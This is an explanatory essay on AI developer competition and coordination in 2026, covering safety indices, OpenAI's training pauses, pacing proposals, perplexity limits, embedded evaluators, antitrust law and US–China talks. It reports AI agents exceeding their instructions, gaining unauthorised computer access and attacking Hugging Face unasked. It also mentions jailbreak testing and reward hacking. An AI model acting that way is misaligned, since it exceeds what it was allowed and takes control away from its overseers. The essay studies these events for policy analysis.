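The top three companies' scores barely changed over seven months of intense competition, even though all three had weakened their promises to pause. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by about half. These declines resemble the private-information case of the 2013 model, in which the weakest teams take the largest risks. They also fit the experiment in which people who fell behind made more unsafe choices. But Meta, which was also behind, rose from sixth place to fourth.

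Shulman and Armstrong's prediction has held up less well. They expected the developers least worried about the danger to take the lead, but the three companies with the best safety scores also make some of the strongest models. Perhaps successful companies can afford more safety staff, or careful companies attract better researchers.

eWeek points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. A company can score well by publishing good documents, even if it doesn't follow them, and a change of a few hundredths could easily be noise. FLI is also not a neutral observer, since its chair, Tegmark, says the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff".

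A test of actual safeguards found large differences too. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR AI tried to get models from four developers to help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The testers got past two models' safeguards fairly cheaply and failed to get past the other two.

This result is relevant to the prediction about the number of competitors, though it doesn't show that rivalry made anyone careless. In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If these four developers were equally likely to win, the winner would have weak safeguards half the time. But all four released their AI models, so anyone looking for help with an attack could choose one with weak safeguards. A new developer can therefore increase the danger even if the others stay as careful as before.

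It is much harder to measure whether more rivals also make each developer less careful, because the number of companies near the frontier has grown while AI has become more capable, more profitable and more widely used. Researchers can't compare the industry with an otherwise identical one that has two developers instead of nine.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. It calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a higher standard and others follow to avoid looking careless to customers, employees or governments. Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023 hoping that competitors would copy it.

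Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters similar to Anthropic's to stop models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices met the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

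This is substantial evidence against the claim that competition can only lower standards. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused the practices to spread, because Anthropic is judging its own influence and its competitors faced many of the same risks and critics. The practices were also relatively inexpensive. Anthropic writes that it could introduce its current safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", but that it may not be able to do the same with those needed for more capable models. Keeping a promise to pause could cost a company far more, and four companies weakened theirs.

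Once several companies use a safeguard, others find it harder to claim that it is impractical. FAR AI used this idea to propose a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already have. Published comparisons can therefore help raise standards, provided that customers or regulators penalise companies that fall short. Law has not always been enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, the leading European company, last, although the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety.

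### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI accepted delays that its rivals could have exploited, after incidents in which its AI systems exceeded their instructions and gained access to computers without authorisation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

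OpenAI said it had extended its automatic monitoring of what models do during training and testing, and that this used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It acknowledged that it had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. That gap might have been an error of judgement or a way to save money and time, but nothing OpenAI published shows that it left the gap because of a competitor.

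OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that during that pause the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use to show that risks are acceptable.

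By November OpenAI had made some of this routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

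Earlier in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. OpenAI then slowed down by itself twice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. So OpenAI had no assurance that its closest competitor would wait.

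OpenAI may have had more self-interested motives. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by delaying a training run. But the shortage can't explain why OpenAI spent more computing power on monitoring, or held back a model it had already trained. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is a more plausible self-interested motive, and it would show that outside pressure can outweigh competition.

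The pauses were also short. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause, whereas Bostrom had worried about a leader that might need six months to finish its safety work. The episode shows that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks after a serious warning, but nobody has yet tested whether one would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

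### The 2013 model and today's industry

The 2013 model correctly assumed that precautions can slow a developer down. Brundage had doubted this, but OpenAI's figures for monitoring and its admitted delays support it, at least for the most advanced systems. The model also correctly assumed that a developer's caution depends on its rivals. The two clearest examples are OpenAI's clause about careless competitors and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because the companies link these changes to competition in their own documents.

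The model assumes a single winner and a single choice of safety level, and neither assumption fits the actual competition well. OpenAI could lose a few weeks and stay in business, and it tightened its safeguards after things went wrong. This room for delay and correction probably explains why standards have not simply collapsed. Companies would have less room if one of them came close to building an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

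Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests also contradicts the model's assumption that teams know how dangerous their systems are. When the evidence is this unclear, a company that wants to keep up can sincerely decide that a risk is acceptable. Competition may do much of its harm by influencing how managers interpret ambiguous tests, without any change in the company's written policy.

With better records, researchers could separate the effect of competition from other causes. Companies could disclose how many days and staff they devoted to testing each model, what problems testers found, and which remained at release. Researchers could then compare these figures with the dates of rivals' launches. If competition is the cause, testing should shrink just after a rival releases a better model and recover when the company regains a clear lead. If better tools are the cause, testing time should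 fall regardless of what rivals do, and testers should still find serious problems at least as reliably as before.

Anthropic's policy could also produce direct evidence. If Anthropic ever goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must explain in its risk report how the comparison with rivals affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

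## Can competing developers slow down together?

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 each lasted about two weeks at most, and none of its rivals had promised to wait. A slowdown of a year or more would probably require several developers to slow down together. The early AI safety community seldom asked for such a slowdown. Yudkowsky preferred plans that one good team could carry out alone, and Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI.

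### Grace's case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, thought the AI safety community was judging two kinds of plan by very different standards. She observed that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She had no firm view on which measures to slow AI were worth taking.

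She began with Scott Alexander's objection that a slowdown would mainly restrain the United States and the more careful companies, so careless developers would build advanced AI first. People also told her that AI researchers would see the safety community as enemies, that a delay would only postpone disaster by a few years, and that safety research works best just before a dangerous system exists, so an early delay would be wasted.

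Grace replied that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, though countries never explicitly agreed to avoid it. She also denied that asking for caution betrays AI researchers, since many of them are worried too and none of them wants to destroy the world.

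Few of her examples involve a rival who could win everything by going ahead alone. Biological weapons come closest, and their history is less encouraging. The 1972 convention that banned them provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

Her answer to the fear of losing a race is stronger. She described a game in which building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then added a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. The payoffs to one player are:

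| This player | The other player | No danger | Certain disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is the better choice if there is no danger, and holding back is better if disaster is certain, whatever the other player does. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, so both building and both holding back are Nash equilibria. With these payoffs, the same is true for any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 per cent.

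That range is far above the median AI researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but it depends on payoffs that Grace invented. Extinction is surely much worse than losing to a competitor, and if a player considers it more than 17 times as bad, even a 5 per cent chance is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. The players would then need some assurance of each other's restraint, but no one would have to act against their own interests.

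This also requires both players to see the danger. A player who thinks the chance of disaster is negligible will build regardless, and the other should then build too. But in a more detailed model, Grace found a case where the cautious player should put everything into safety even against an opponent who puts everything into speed. In that case, half of the safety work carries over to the opponent, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a better chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result would not hold if the opponent ignored the research.

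### The letter of March 2023

Three months later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols.

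Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, but not those of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but the company kept extending GPT-4. Musk had registered xAI as a company two weeks before the letter appeared. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not call for a slowdown.

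The letter made the subject respectable but did not change what developers did. It also gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, the head of one of those companies called for what he named "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

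Amodei gave two reasons. First, since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked machines to take over the whole internet.

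His plan had three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside experts lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
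- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

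The old objection that safety research works best late is reasonable for laboratory work, but less convincing for the rest of what the 2023 letter called for. People could have trained auditors, written common standards and settled the legal questions without a deceptive model to study. By Amodei's own estimate, a much worse incident would become possible in perhaps six to twelve months, and embedded evaluators were only about to start work.

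Musk responded, "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Of their chiefs, only Musk, who was just starting his company, had signed the letter in 2023.

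Critics suspected Amodei of self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The suspicion is fair for some limits, such as a cap on how much each company may improve in a year, which would keep the leader in the lead. A ceiling on capability would instead stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up.

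In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

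### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a ceiling on capability. On 22 November its chief scientist published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would adopt the same metric. He recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

A model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always assigned the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

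OpenAI measures a model's loss on computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects the next group of new abilities to emerge at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

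Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their successor, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss.

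A developer that reached the ceiling would therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought this could be the more dangerous path. Reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking, one of the problems discussed in the 2016 paper Amodei co-wrote. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. Each company now tests its models on its own code, so their figures can't be compared.

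Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between the two releases, which may distort the comparison. If the figures are roughly right, a perplexity limit at GPT-4's level, about where the 2023 letter proposed stopping, would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

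In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on the first stage of training would slow AI progress. He compared models that anyone can download. Those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best downloadable models overall. At that rate, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, which would have a strong incentive to improve the later stages of training if a limit blocked the first.

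Larsen, Lifland and Westover, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, found the proposal worth adopting despite its faults. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), they gave an example of how a company could cheat. It could train an excellent model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would easily meet the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether it was a trick. The forecasters thought an outside body could easily build a common test for all companies, and noted that Pachocki had not said who would judge compliance.

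Early AI safety researchers were more worried that progress would build up unused under a limit on AI development. A company that stops at the limit can keep finding better training methods, so capability could jump if the limit is lifted or someone breaks it. A limit also lets slower companies catch up, and in the 2013 race model, a close rival makes the leader less careful. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce both problems, as long as each step also required better safeguards.

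Publishing the figures also carries a risk. Pachocki admitted that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and in the 2013 model such information can make a race between hostile rivals more dangerous. An auditor could avoid this by telling each company only whether the others were within the limit. That would give companies the assurance they need without revealing to any of them that it is slightly behind.

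In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. They would then shift some of it from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In an illustrative example, capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of a company's computing power to 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think governments would need to use that year to arrange something more lasting. This approach covers every stage of training, but auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and companies would have an incentive to label as many as possible as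 safety research.

### Who would check

All of these plans depend on outsiders who can see what a company is doing, and that part has moved fastest. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

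These arrangements are a real improvement on the panels DeepMind set up in the 2010s, whose members could object but saw only what the company chose to show them. But the evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners, who have a regulator behind them and can't be asked to leave. Their access depends on agreements with the companies, and a redaction or delay could matter most when the findings are bad. Companies have a growing reason to want control over evaluators' access and reports, because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Rupture Brief, alleging that it had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing.

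METR has staff or agreements at both companies, so it might be able to confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise. So far, neither company has promised the other anything that METR could check.

### Competition law

American antitrust law may discourage competing developers from slowing down together. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. It allows companies to behave alike if each decides for itself. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was by then called. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked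 the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Both could be right about different kinds of work. Companies can share a method for catching dangerous behaviour without restricting anyone's output. A promise to delay a better product if a rival does the same would slow the race, but it is much riskier legally. Pachocki tries to avoid that risk by proposing that each developer adopt the limit individually. But developers would get little reassurance from limits that their rivals might drop at any time, and the more firmly each developer tied its promise to the others', the more the promises would look like an agreement.

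Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They had good reason to be wary, because a safety exemption could also cover a deal to keep prices high or newcomers out. Guidance would clarify which talks the authorities consider harmless, but private customers could still sue. A law that set the limit itself, like the legislation Amodei proposed in November, would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other.

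David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, replied to the calls for pacing that companies are already free to slow down. He is right that no law makes a company train its next model, and OpenAI showed that a company can pause on its own. His reply is a fair test of sincerity for steps a company could take alone, such as giving evaluators access or spending more on monitoring, but it doesn't answer the argument for coordination. In Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a player who holds back alone gets −10, the worst possible result at those odds, while two who hold back together get 0. Someone can therefore sincerely want a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, but unfortunately someone who wants neither can make the same argument.

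### China

Even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei argued that the United States could pace development without losing its lead, and Anthropic wants the government to protect that lead by refusing to sell China the most advanced chips. This could give American developers time to slow down. But Amodei also hoped for a delay of a year or two. If Chinese companies are less than a year behind, democratic countries could not delay that long by themselves and stay ahead.

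The chip controls also make a global slowdown harder to arrange. China would have to cooperate on safety with a country that was trying to hold its industry back, and it could reasonably suspect that a joint limit served the same purpose. But Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

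After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed as a hotline. In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

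An incident channel is valuable even between enemies, because it can stop one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training or offered to let the other inspect its data centres. Grace hoped that both would restrain their own companies out of self-preservation, without a treaty. That remains possible, but each government would have to believe that its own AI could escape its control, not only that the other side's might be used against it.

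### What binds anyone

By early December 2026 the various promises stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laws in California, New York and the European Union | Binding | Developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Working since October | Access for METR on terms Anthropic set out |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements announced in November | Access within an agreed scope |
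| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Announced | Laboratories establish safety standards and best practices, by Altman's account |
| Common perplexity limits | Proposed | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's five principles | Outline for a law, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic | Nothing from other companies |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced | Communication, with no limit on development |

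None of these requires a developer to stop at a particular level of capability. The companies have been much quicker to agree to inspection than to limits an inspector could find them breaking. Inspection alone is less of a burden on them, but agreeing to it first may also be sensible, since Kaplan and Pachocki had not yet agreed on what to measure, and a badly chosen limit could push companies towards riskier methods.

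Evidence that coordination works would have to come from a case where a company gave something up. Suppose two developers each announced a limit, and one was ready to train a model that would cross it. The agreement would have changed what both did if that company waited for months, outside evaluators confirmed that it was not making the same gains by another method, and its rival also stopped on reaching the limit. The case would not count if the slowdown ended as soon as one of them fell behind or began only because both were short of computers, or if the limit was so high that nobody reached it.
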